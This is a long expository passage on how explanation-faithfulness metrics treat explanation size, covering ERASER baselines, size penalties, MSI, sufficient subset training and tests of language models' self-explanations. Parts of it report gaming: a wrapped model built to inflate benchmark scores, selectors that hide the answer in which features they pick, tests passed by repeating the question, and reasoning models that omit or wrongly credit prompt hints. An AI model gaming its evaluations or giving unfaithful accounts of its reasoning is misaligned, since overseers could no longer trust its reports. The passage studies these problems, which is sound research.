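Random weights still did well in some tests after the correction. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, they had the highest corrected comprehensiveness of all nine methods with one of the two models. With a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they beat three of the seven real methods on corrected sufficiency for IMDb. Real methods mostly beat random weights only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation, although Huang and Chan say the cause may be either badly ranked words or the model's need for context.

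They also checked whether the corrected scores simply favour dense maps, and concluded that they don't, because random weights are the most evenly spread yet generally score poorly. The corrected scores don't favour sparse maps either. A method that marked 80 words and one that marked 8 are tested with the same expected number of words, so the score no longer depends on how many words each method originally marked as important.

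### Fixed budgets and averages

The ERASER benchmark already contained simpler ways to keep an explanation's size from distorting a comparison, such as fixing the number of words it names. For methods that give each word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues took the top *k* words, with *k* set to the average length of the passages that annotators had marked in that dataset. Since every method must name *k* words, none can gain by naming more, and including a word that didn't affect the prediction leaves less room for words that did.

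Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared methods that highlight single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer passages. A pair of passages contains more words than the other two kinds of item, so comparing each method's top item would favour the passages. They therefore counted the distinct words in the highlighted passages and added items to the other explanations until they had the same number. At equal size, passages had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12 comparisons but never the best comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute the second result to extra words that make the passages readable but often contribute nothing to the prediction. In this case a fixed word budget did penalise padding, because the padding took the place of words that mattered.

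A fixed-length list can force an explanation to include words that don't affect the model's prediction, and the best of these padded lists can still get a perfect score.

DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over several budgets (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words), which makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. The average has the same limitation as the insertion and deletion curves, since it measures how well the explanation ranks the words but not where it would have stopped.

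### Comparison with random sets of equal size

ERASER also reports a baseline score for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. On BoolQ, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a sufficiency loss of only 0.022, but random rankings did better, at 0.005. On film reviews, the loss for attention was larger, at 0.097, but this is much better evidence for the method because random rankings had a loss of 0.330.

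Sun and colleagues also use random words as a baseline, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts this baseline and their equalised word counts. Highlighted single words consistently beat random ones on both tests. Word pairs and passages did not reliably beat random words on sufficiency in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with longer texts. The random selections only approximately match the explanations in size, because the number of random words is based on the dataset average, not the number highlighted in each text.

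A comparison of this kind can penalise length if the evaluator lets each explanation keep its own size and subtracts the score of random sets of that size. In the loan example, the leads over random sets are:

| Explanation | Features named | Lead on sufficiency | Lead on comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C | 10 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 |

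D gets no credit because it names all 20 features, so a random set of the same size is identical to it. C scores lower than A because ten features chosen at random often include one or both of the features that move the output. Of these repairs, only this one separates A, C and D without a penalty term.

The comparison with random sets does not settle whether B or C is worse. C, which has both causes, does better on the sufficiency test, and B does better on the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the uncorrected sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that an evaluator has to justify choosing one test over the other by what the explanation is for. The evaluator also has to look at how far an explanation beats random sets, because C beats them comfortably on both tests and would pass if it only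 had to do better than chance.

### Raising both scores without changing the explanation

Even at equal size, these scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the fact that a text reduced to its named words, or stripped of them, is easy to tell from a normal text. They trained a detector to recognise which kind of input it was looking at and wrapped it around an existing model:

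- For a normal text, the wrapped model gives its usual answer.
- For the named words alone, it reports 100% confidence in the answer.
- For a text without the named words, it reports 0%.

The predictions and explanations stayed the same on normal texts, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews with attention-based explanations, and from 0.03 to 0.73 on BoolQ with Integrated Gradients. Length did not cause these gains, since every explanation consisted of the top 10% of the words.

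Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency loss so that high is good for both scores. When the two are added, *m*(*x*) cancels:

[*m*(*r* alone) − *m*(*x*)] + [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)] = *m*(*r* alone) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

The sum therefore can't exceed 1. For film reviews, the average sum was 0.14 with the original model and 0.78 with the wrapped one. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.77, about twice the 0.37 that LIME, the best real method, scored without it. (The paper prints identical figures for random words on BoolQ, which may be a copying error in one of the two.) An explanation that names every word would also score well, even without the wrapper. If a two-class model were 95% confident in its label for a review and 50% confident in that label for an empty text, the explanation would score 0.45.

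The trick requires control of the model, so it is mainly a danger when developers report scores for their own systems. Someone comparing several explanation methods on one unmodified model needn't worry about a hidden detector, but the model's reaction to altered text can still distort the scores by accident. Newer tests have reduced this problem without removing it. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text, even when they control how much text is retained.

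A limit on length would also miss explanations that merely encode the answer. An explainer trained together with a classifier could select a full stop from every review it considers positive and a comma from the others. The classifier can learn this code, and a length limit would allow it because each explanation is a single punctuation mark. The EVAL-X test is meant to catch such codes by judging the selected text with a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts instead of the explainer's selections. But Hsia and colleagues found two ways of encoding the answer that get the best possible EVAL-X scores.

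## How is a penalty for size built into a score or a method?

An evaluator who has no list of real causes can still discourage long explanations by including a penalty for length in the score. Methods that search for an explanation can include the same penalty in the quantity they optimise. In both cases, someone has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter explanation.

### The weight as an exchange rate

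The simplest design adds up the mask's values and subtracts a multiple of the total. The method looks for the mask with the highest

output with only the marked features kept − λ × sum of mask values

The weight λ is the price of naming one more feature. In the loan example, the probability of refusal is 0.9 with both movers, 0.4 with one and 0.2 with neither. The scores at four prices are:

| Explanation | Features named | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 |
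|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, one mover | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| A, the two movers | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C, both movers and eight extras | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
| D, all 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −1.10 | −7.10 |

A ranks ahead of C and D for any penalty λ above zero. C, which has eight extras, beats B, which has one omission, when λ is below about 0.056 and loses to it above that. When λ exceeds 0.35, the empty list is the best explanation.

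A wide range of values for λ works here because the other 18 features have no effect. In most real models, many features have small effects, and λ sets how large an effect must be for a feature to be listed. A feature that raises the probability by 0.02 belongs on the list when λ is 0.01 but not when λ is 0.1.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that the terms in such a sum have no common unit. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi combined the model's output, the mask's area and a penalty for ragged edges. Weighting these terms differently produced different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

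SEAMS, a recent method described in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), gives each mask an adjustable area budget and adds a penalty of 2.0 times that budget, whatever output the mask has to preserve. If the output is a single class probability, one percentage point of area adds the same penalty as a shift of about 0.14 from the original probability, because the method squares the error. If the output is the model's internal summary of the whole image, a list of 384 numbers, the same weight sets a different trade-off between area and error. On one model, the average budget was 1.7% of the image for the class probability and 8.6% for the summary. Some of that difference arises because the summary contains more information, but how much can't be determined from these figures.

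Published weights can also be hard to interpret. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to draw masks using a weight of 0.001 on the mask's average value. With the weight as printed, marking the whole image would add only 0.001 to the loss, the same as a drop in the class probability from 0.9 to 0.8991. The smoothness term wouldn't penalize a full mask, which is perfectly smooth. The published masks fit their objects closely, so the software may have scaled the area term differently.

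### A limit on area

Fong and colleagues' alternative is to fix the area and optimise only the output. For a chosen share *a* of the image, the method finds the smooth mask of that size that keeps the model's output highest. It then repeats the search for several sizes and picks the smallest that reaches a target:

*a*\* = smallest *a* for which the output with the best mask of size *a* is at least *t*

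The resulting mask is called *extremal* because no smaller mask reaches the target. It resembles a minimum-size sufficient set, except that the rest of the image is blurred rather than free to take any value.

To enforce the limit, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. It penalizes the squared distance between the two lists with a very large weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice. The weight is meant only to make the mask meet the limit almost exactly, not to trade size off against the rest of the objective.

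In a photograph of a porcupine, the best mask covering about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

The choice of explanation now depends on the target *t* instead of λ. In the loan example, a target of 0.9 gives A and a target of 0.4 gives B. Fong and colleagues set the target at the model's score for the unaltered image. They tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, so an object that needs 22% of the image gets a 40% mask. The claim that no smaller mask would reach the target also assumes that the search found the best mask at every size.

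A penalised mask can become too small for the test used to evaluate it. One test in the SEAMS paper keeps the top 10% of pixels and fills in the rest from their surroundings. The model's average probability for the original class was 79.6% after 50 steps of optimisation but 73.1% after 500, because longer optimisation makes the mask sparser and leaves fewer pixels with a meaningful rank. The top 10% then includes pixels that the mask barely distinguishes from the rest.

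A size penalty also favors masks that omit whatever the filler already supplies. SEAMS fills much of the unmarked area with a blurred copy of the same photograph, and its small masks were sufficient only in combination with that blur. When plain grey replaced the blur, the average class probability across ten test images fell from 0.93 to 0.68. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it fell from 1.00 to 0.26.

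### Information and spread

The *information bottleneck* measures size by how much the masked input reveals about the original. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, write the quantity to minimise as

I(original, masked input) − β × I(masked input, answer)

I(A, B) is the *mutual information* of A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalizes everything the mask lets through, and the second rewards what helps predict the answer. β weights the second term, so a larger β allows larger masks, the opposite of λ's effect.

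Neither term is practical to compute for images. Singh and colleagues replace the second with the ordinary prediction error on the masked image, and the first with the mask's *entropy*. They convert the mask's values into shares *p* that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and compute

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Entropy is low when a few features have nearly all the weight and highest when every feature has the same weight. Some researchers prefer it to a sum of mask values, which they say gives blurrier masks.

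The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, also measures spread. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals the share of features left unmarked. The next table gives three measures for the loan explanations. The entropies use a softmax temperature of 0.1, chosen for this example so that the marked features get nearly all the weight.

| Explanation | Sum of mask | Entropy | Gini index |
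|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 0 | 3.00 | undefined |
| B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 20 | 3.00 | 0 |

An extra feature increases an entropy penalty more when the list is short. Going from two features to three adds 0.41, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.10. The empty mask and the full mask get the same penalty because each has the same value throughout. So unlike a penalty on the sum of mask values, an entropy penalty doesn't push a method toward marking nothing.

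Spread measures can also detect a flat mask with small values. If all 20 features have a weight of 0.01, the sum is 0.2, less than for B, but the entropy is at its maximum and the Gini index is 0.

### Area against probability

Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a score for finished explanations. An evaluator draws the tightest rectangle around everything the explanation marks, crops the image to it, resizes the crop and gives it to the classifier. If *a* is the crop's share of the image and *p* the probability of the class in question, the score is

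score = log(*a*) − log(*p*)

A lower score is better. A crop with area 0.25 and probability 0.90 scores −1.39 + 0.11 = −1.28. A crop with area 0.90 and probability 0.95 scores −0.11 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the small gain in probability doesn't make up for the much larger area. The score treats any area below 0.05 as 0.05, so that tiny crops don't get extreme scores.

The score has no weight to choose, but it still fixes the trade-off between area and probability. It equals log(*a*/*p*), so halving the area makes up for halving the probability. A 5% crop that the classifier gives a probability of only 0.18 therefore ties with the 25% crop at 0.90, though few readers would call the smaller crop an equally good explanation.

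Dabkowski and Gal applied the score to ImageNet photographs and a classifier called GoogLeNet:

| Region | Average score (low is good) |
|---|---|
| Box drawn by a person around the object | 0.284 |
| Their masking network | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

The central box does not depend on what is in the picture, yet it scores 0.721 better than the whole image. Its smaller area accounts for 0.693 of that, because log(0.5) is −0.693. The classifier's predictions improved only slightly.

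Because the score penalises the size of the rectangle, including irrelevant pixels inside it adds no penalty, but one stray pixel in a far corner can stretch it across the image and raise the penalty. Cropping avoids artificial mask edges, which can affect a classifier's output.

*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects that the score favours a map of a dog's face over a map of the whole dog, since the face is enough for the classifier. It instead measures the share of the map's total weight that falls inside a box around the object. This removes the bias towards the face, but a map can get a full score for highlighting parts of the dog that the classifier ignored.

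The objection is fair if the classifier would also have recognised the dog from its body. SEAMS similarly tends to mark only one or a few objects in photographs that show several of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, because these are enough to preserve the prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as a direct consequence of asking for a minimal sufficient region, not as a failure.

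Dabkowski and Gal's training objective partly avoids the problem by also considering the *smallest destroying region*, the smallest part of the image that must be removed to prevent a confident classification. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region showed part of one seal's face, which was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to hide the evidence for every seal. Similarly, when either high debts or a low income would justify the refusal, one is sufficient, but both must be removed to prevent it.

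### A harmonic mean

ADCC, the combined score that Poppi and colleagues proposed after their experiment with an almost uniform heatmap, takes the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherence + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop)]

Complexity is the map's average weight, and drop is the share of the model's score that masking the image removes. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the map matches the one the same method produces for the masked image.

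As with F1, one very low component pulls the whole ADCC score down. A full mask has a complexity of 1, so 1 − complexity is 0 and ADCC is 0. A nearly empty mask has almost no complexity, but it usually removes most of the model's score, which also lowers ADCC.

The effect on real methods is milder. On ResNet-50, Score-CAM had a much lower drop than Grad-CAM but covered about twice as much of the image. If both methods had perfect coherence, their average results would give ADCC scores of about 0.78 for Score-CAM and 0.79 for Grad-CAM, so the size penalty would cancel Score-CAM's advantage in drop.

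### Minimality-Sufficiency Integration

Singh and colleagues designed their score, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), for cases where insertion and deletion can't tell a focused map from a bloated one. It starts by choosing a threshold α between 0 and 1. Pixels with values above α count as relevant, and the score is

MSI = base score − mask penalty

The mask penalty is the share of pixels that count as relevant. The base score is the average of two differences:

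- the model's accuracy when it sees only the relevant pixels, minus its accuracy when it sees only the others
- the average accuracy as the relevant pixels appear in order of importance, minus the average accuracy as they disappear in that order

The paper compares a small mask and a large one for the same image of a handwritten digit:

| | Small mask | Large mask |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | 0.981 | 0.986 |
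| Base score | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mask penalty | 0.247 | 0.887 |
| MSI | 0.617 | −0.019 |

The large mask is slightly better before the penalty and much worse after it. Almost all of the difference in MSI comes from the 64 percentage points of extra area.

MSI subtracts 0.01 from the base score for each percentage point of area marked. This penalty can decide a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Grad-CAM had a base score of 0.374 and the paper's own method, LAX, had 0.345. LAX still scored higher on MSI, 0.007 against −0.225, because it marked 34% of the pixels and Grad-CAM marked 60%. LAX also has an advantage because it trains its explanations towards the same two goals that MSI measures.

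The penalty doesn't guarantee that a map marking every pixel comes last. Singh and colleagues' other results imply that the model classifies about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly. If it gets 10% right from blank images, the chance level for ten classes, such a map would have a base score of 0.84 and an MSI of −0.16. All five established methods in that comparison scored lower, between −0.206 and −0.367.

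MSI also depends on the threshold α. A pixel with a value of 0.45 counts towards the penalty when α is 0.4 but not when it is 0.5. The paper uses 0.5 for digits and birds and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, and it recommends choosing the value that gives the highest MSI for the model and dataset.

### How the scores rank the four letters

The scores rank B and C differently in the loan example. The figures below use the refusal probability in place of accuracy and the share of features named as the area, and they leave coherence out of ADCC.

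| Explanation | log(area) − log(probability), low is good | ADCC without coherence, high is good | MSI, high is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | −1.39 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| B, one mover | −2.08 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| A, the two movers | −2.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| C, both movers and eight extras | −0.59 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| D, all 20 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.30 |

All three scores rank A first. Dabkowski and Gal's score ranks B a close second and ranks even the empty list above C. The other two rank C above B. Only MSI ranks the empty list below D. An evaluator who chooses one of these scores therefore also chooses how heavily to penalize omissions, although none of the formulas has an explicit parameter for that.

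### The trade-off during training

A size penalty can also help to train the model itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call their version *sufficient subset training*. The network returns a prediction and a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and features with values of at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then sees the input again with the other features altered. Training minimises

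prediction error + λ × change in the prediction on the altered input + ξ × sum of the feature values

The full set of features is perfectly faithful but as large as possible, while the empty set is as small as possible but usually has poor faithfulness. The coefficient ξ controls where the network's explanations fall between these extremes. In tests on handwritten digits with the unmarked pixels set to zero, a larger ξ gave smaller and less faithful explanations.

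When ξ approached zero, however, the explanations settled at 50% of the pixels rather than 100%. Bassan and colleagues think this comes from the cutoff. The feature values start at random on either side of 0.5, and an arbitrary half of the pixels is probably already enough to identify a digit, so nothing moves the values far from where they began. The size of an unpenalised explanation can therefore reflect the starting values and the cutoff more than what the model needs.

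The paper also compares its networks with three methods that explain ordinary networks after training. For ImageNet, faithfulness is the share of images whose prediction stayed the same when an attack slightly changed the unmarked pixels.

| Method | Pixels marked | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% |

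Larger explanations were more faithful, but with strongly diminishing returns. Marking 79% of the image instead of 20% raised faithfulness by only two points. Handwritten digits were an exception, where sufficient subset training marked the fewest pixels (1.4%) and had the highest faithfulness (99.3%). These comparisons aren't fully equivalent, because the new training changes the network as well as the explanation. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 points.

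*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the trade-off. Its system, XSEC, detects phishing websites, malware and network attacks by comparing selected features of an input with typical patterns it has learned. The training objective has separate terms for small masks, for mask values close to 0 or 1, for inputs that lie close to a pattern, and for masks that differ from one another. Removing any of the first three terms lowered the fidelity of the explanations on several datasets. The paper reports this for the three terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the term for small masks.

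The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bassan and colleagues let the explanation grow, and fixing more features makes it easier to preserve a prediction. Shreekumar and colleagues took the same number of top-ranked features from every version of the system, so longer masks did not have that advantage. A size penalty can make the whole set of named features less faithful and still improve the ranking within it.

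### Collapse to an empty mask

When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the term that keeps the masks different from one another, the masks for phishing websites became all zeros, so the explanations gave every feature an importance of zero. The system also could no longer tell websites apart, because multiplying any input by a mask of zeros gives the same result.

This could happen because a mask of zeros has the smallest possible size and all its values are exactly 0 or 1, so it gets a perfect result on both terms that apply to masks alone. Only the terms for correct predictions and for closeness to a pattern could have prevented this, and evidently they didn't.

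The danger is greatest early in training. Until a network has learned how to use a feature, naming it costs something and gains nothing. Ellinson and colleagues therefore raise the penalty gradually in Hide&Seek:

penalty weight at step *t* of *T* = (*t*/*T*)² × final weight

Halfway through training, the penalty has a quarter of its final weight. In experiments, this schedule led to a lower final loss and better feature selection than a constant weight.

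Dabkowski and Gal's network receives an image and the name of a class, and it should produce an empty mask if the image doesn't contain that class. At first the network always marked the main object, whichever class was named. They fixed this by giving it a false class name in 30% of the training cases and counting only the area penalty for those cases.

### Masks that pass on the answer

A small mask can also do well because the choice of features itself reveals the answer. For example, a selector could keep full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. Jethani and colleagues, who first described the problem in 2021, showed that a selector can use such a code whenever there are at least as many features as possible answers.

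In sufficient subset training, when random values replaced the unmarked pixels, the networks marked only 0.65% of each handwritten digit, or about five of its 784 pixels, yet the prediction stayed the same 99% of the time. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit, so the networks may instead have learned to encode their answers in the choice of pixels, although the published figures aren't enough to tell.

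Ellinson and colleagues prove that a size penalty can reward such codes. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. Temperature matters every day because it determines which sales count, but it affects profit only through whether the day is warm or cold. They call temperature a *switch feature*.

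Suppose that training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the number of features named, and that features left out appear to the predictor as a fixed value such as 0. The proof starts from an honest selector, which always names temperature, and builds a cheaper one:

1. On cold days, the new selector names the same features as the honest one.
2. On warm days, it leaves out temperature.
3. The new predictor treats a missing temperature as a sign that the day is warm.
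4. On cold days, the predictions and the length of the list are unchanged.
5. On warm days, the predictions are also unchanged, because the exact temperature never mattered. But the list is one feature shorter, so the penalty is lower by λ.

If half the days are warm, temperature is missing from half of the explanations, and the average loss falls by λ/2. The honest selector therefore doesn't minimise the training objective. This is true for any λ above zero, so a smaller penalty reduces the advantage of cheating but doesn't remove it.

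More generally, the selector can leave out a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. By the theorem, such a solution exists and has a lower loss than the honest one, but training may not find it. Other codes could leave the feature out even more often.

In three artificial datasets, a switch feature was negative in half the cases and positive in the other half, so under the theorem a selector can omit it in 50% of cases. INVASE selected it in about 51%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of the real causes across the datasets, and would have found at least 99.8% in each if it had always selected the switch. L2X selected the switch in about 58% of cases, but it found only around half of all the real causes, so its omissions of the switch are weaker evidence of a code.

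The theorem applies when the selector and the predictor train together and the predictor can see which features are missing. REAL-x prevents them from developing a shared code by first training the predictor on randomly chosen subsets of features. REAL-x selected the switch every time. Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces missing features with values drawn at random from the data, so a missing temperature looks like an ordinary one. Its median rate of selecting the switch was also 100%.

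When the model being explained is already trained, no code can be learned, but a mask can still affect the answer directly. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Even filling the masked area with a plain colour can mislead the classifier, since green could suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". They make such effects less likely by smoothing the masks and randomly varying the filler during training.

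Random replacement rules out leakage completely only if the mask contains just zeros and ones and the replacements fit the features that remain. Hide&Seek meets neither condition, because it uses intermediate mask values and draws each replacement independently. It still named the switch more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated, but the rest of its lists could be wrong. In one test on highly correlated columns from real credit card records, it found 67% of the real causes, and 26% of the features it named were not real causes, while INVASE made no errors.

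## Do language models name too many causes?

A language model usually faces no penalty for naming more causes when it explains its own answer, so it can mention any fact in the question. Tests show that models cite facts as reasons even when those facts had no effect on their answers. They often cite facts that look relevant to the task, whether or not those facts mattered, but often leave out a hint in the prompt or a person's social group even when it changed the answer.

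### Inserting a word

To tell whether a model has cited a fact that didn't affect its answer, a tester needs to know the fact's effect. In 2023, Atanasova and co-authors measured such effects by inserting a random word into a question and running the model again. Siegel and colleagues give two examples with Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, which had to decide whether a text supports a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

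In the first example, the text describes a teacher warning her students in a museum, and the second sentence describes a teacher trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen gave "neutral" a probability of 100%. After the testers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 97%, and its new explanation mentioned "exultantly". In the other example, inserting "greyish" before "building" changed Qwen's answer from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%), but the explanation did not mention "greyish".

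Three tests turn such cases into a score:

- The *Counterfactual Test* (CT) takes only the insertions that changed the answer. The score is the share of them that the explanation mentions.
- The *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT) takes all insertions. The score is the correlation between mentioning the word (1 or 0) and the amount of probability that moved between answers, which was 0.97 for "exultantly" and 0.94 for "greyish".
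- The *phi-CCT* also takes all insertions, but correlates mentioning the word with whether the top answer changed (1 or 0).

CT is therefore the same as recall, and phi-CCT is the phi coefficient, computed over thousands of questions with one inserted word each. CCT needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release, whereas phi-CCT needs only the text of the answers. phi-CCT is a good substitute for CCT. Across the experiments of Siegel and colleagues, it accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while CT accounted for only 9%.

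### Passing by repeating the question

A model that copies out the whole question as its explanation mentions every inserted word, so it gets a perfect CT score. Siegel and colleagues call a test *α-gameable* if some model can score at least α, given unlimited data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of the words' effects. They prove that CT is 1-gameable using the example of a model that guesses its answers at random and repeats every question, so its mentions carry no information about which words changed its answers.

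The two correlational tests are at most 0-gameable:

1. If mentions are independent of effects, the average of their product equals the product of their averages.
2. The difference between those two quantities, the covariance, is therefore 0.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the expected score approaches 0 as the number of insertions grows.

This covers a model that repeats a random nine questions out of ten, but strictly not one that always repeats everything, because that model's correlation is undefined, just as phi is undefined for the refusal letter that lists all 20 features.

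A test that resists this trick can still be unsafe to train on. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for its score on the test might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts only those.

The tests are also weaker evidence about long lists than they seem to be, because each one checks only a single inserted word per explanation. If Qwen had cited "exultantly" and then five words that had no effect, its score would have been the same. The false positive rate here is the chance that an explanation mentions a random word that had no effect, not the share of an explanation that is wrong. It also counts every appearance of the word, even in a quotation of the sentence or a remark that the word is irrelevant. Counting these mentions overstates how often models present such words as causes, although the tests also miss synonyms.

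### Why concise explanations scored higher

Siegel and colleagues ran the tests on 75 models from 13 families, using three datasets: e-SNLI, which has the sentence pairs described above; ECQA, which has common-sense questions with five options; and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. They made 20,000 insertions in each dataset, using only the 5% of candidates that Qwen 2.5 72B rated most natural. They asked the 41 models trained to follow instructions for "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" and "very comprehensive" explanations, and also tested them with no instruction about length.

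The earlier figure of 1.4% comes from Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, where about 280 of the 20,000 inserted words changed the answer. The model's concise explanations scored higher than its comprehensive ones on both correlational tests. The invented figures below show how this can happen even when the longer explanations better distinguish the words that changed the answer from those that didn't.

| | Concise | Comprehensive |
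|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 40% (112 of 280) | 80% (224 of 280) |
| Idle words mentioned | 5% (986 of 19,720) | 30% (5,916 of 19,720) |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Phi | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Phi if half of all insertions mattered | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The comprehensive setting doubles recall, but with so few influential words, the almost 5,000 extra mentions of idle words outweigh the gain.

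Length also complicates comparisons between kinds of model. *Pretrained* models, which have only learned to continue text, needed human-written example explanations, and they imitated their length. On ComVE and e-SNLI, where the human explanations were shorter than those of instruction-trained models, the pretrained models mentioned fewer influential words and fewer idle ones. On ECQA, where the human explanations were longer, they mentioned more of both. The number of factors a model names therefore depends partly on the examples in its prompt.

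### One score from five lengths

Siegel and colleagues designed F-AUROC so that neither the share of insertions that matter nor a model's usual length would sway the comparison. It treats the five length settings as five cut-offs of one explainer:

1. For each setting, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of idle words mentioned.
2. Add the points for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1), plus the corner (1, 0).
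3. Draw the tightest outline around all the points that has no dents, and measure the area inside.

The outline can have straight edges because a user could reach any point on them by switching at random between two settings. With the invented figures above, the area is 0.79. The concise setting alone would give 0.68 and the comprehensive one 0.75, so a model that can do both scores higher. If mentions are independent of effects, every point falls on the diagonal and the area is 0.5, the lowest possible score.

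F-AUROC doesn't penalize a model for giving long explanations by default, so it can't show whether the model's ordinary explanations name too many causes. Two models with identical curves could give explanations of very different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify one.

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure in the study rose with accuracy on the underlying task. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the larger ones could mention more of the influential words while mentioning uninfluential ones at the same rate. Changing the length instruction mostly moved a model along its own curve relating these two rates. Siegel and colleagues caution that on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones that sound most plausible to people, so a model could score well by giving plausible reasons without any insight into itself.

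### Crediting a hint that changed nothing

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested a larger intervention than a random adjective. It added hints to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and compared the model's answers with and without the hint. A faithful explanation should say that the hint switched the answer to B if it did, and should not credit the hint if it didn't. GPT-4o judged whether each response described the hint as an influence rather than merely repeating it.

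The study covered seven ordinary models and three *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. It tested each model's written reasoning as the explanation. The table shows the reasoning models' results for two of the seven hints. In the "black square" hint, a black square marks the correct option in a series of easy examples and then appears next to an option in the real question.

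| Hint | Model | Hint switched the answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 if credited at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.0% | 68% | 24% | 36% | 11% |
| Professor | DeepSeek R1 | 14.0% | 59% | 63% | 61% | 23% |
| Professor | Qwen QwQ-32B | 11.7% | 47% | 68% | 55% | 19% |
| Black square | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.1% | 35% | 88% | 50% | 22% |
| Black square | DeepSeek R1 | 9.7% | 25% | 68% | 37% | 14% |
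| Black square | Qwen QwQ-32B | 12.0% | 17% | 87% | 29% | 14% |

When Gemini credited the professor, it was wrong by this standard about three times in four. The figures imply that it credited the professor in about 14% of the questions where the hint had not switched its answer, compared with 6% for DeepSeek R1 and 3% for Qwen. Its precision was also low because the hint rarely switched its answer. If the hint had switched its answer as often as it switched DeepSeek's, its precision would have been 45% with the same error rates.

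Some of these wrong credits are debatable, because the precision figures include questions where the professor endorsed the option the model would have chosen anyway. If the professor's endorsement would also have been enough on its own to produce that answer, the case is like that of the lender with two sufficient grounds for a refusal. Removing the hint would not change the answer, but calling the hint irrelevant would be too strong.

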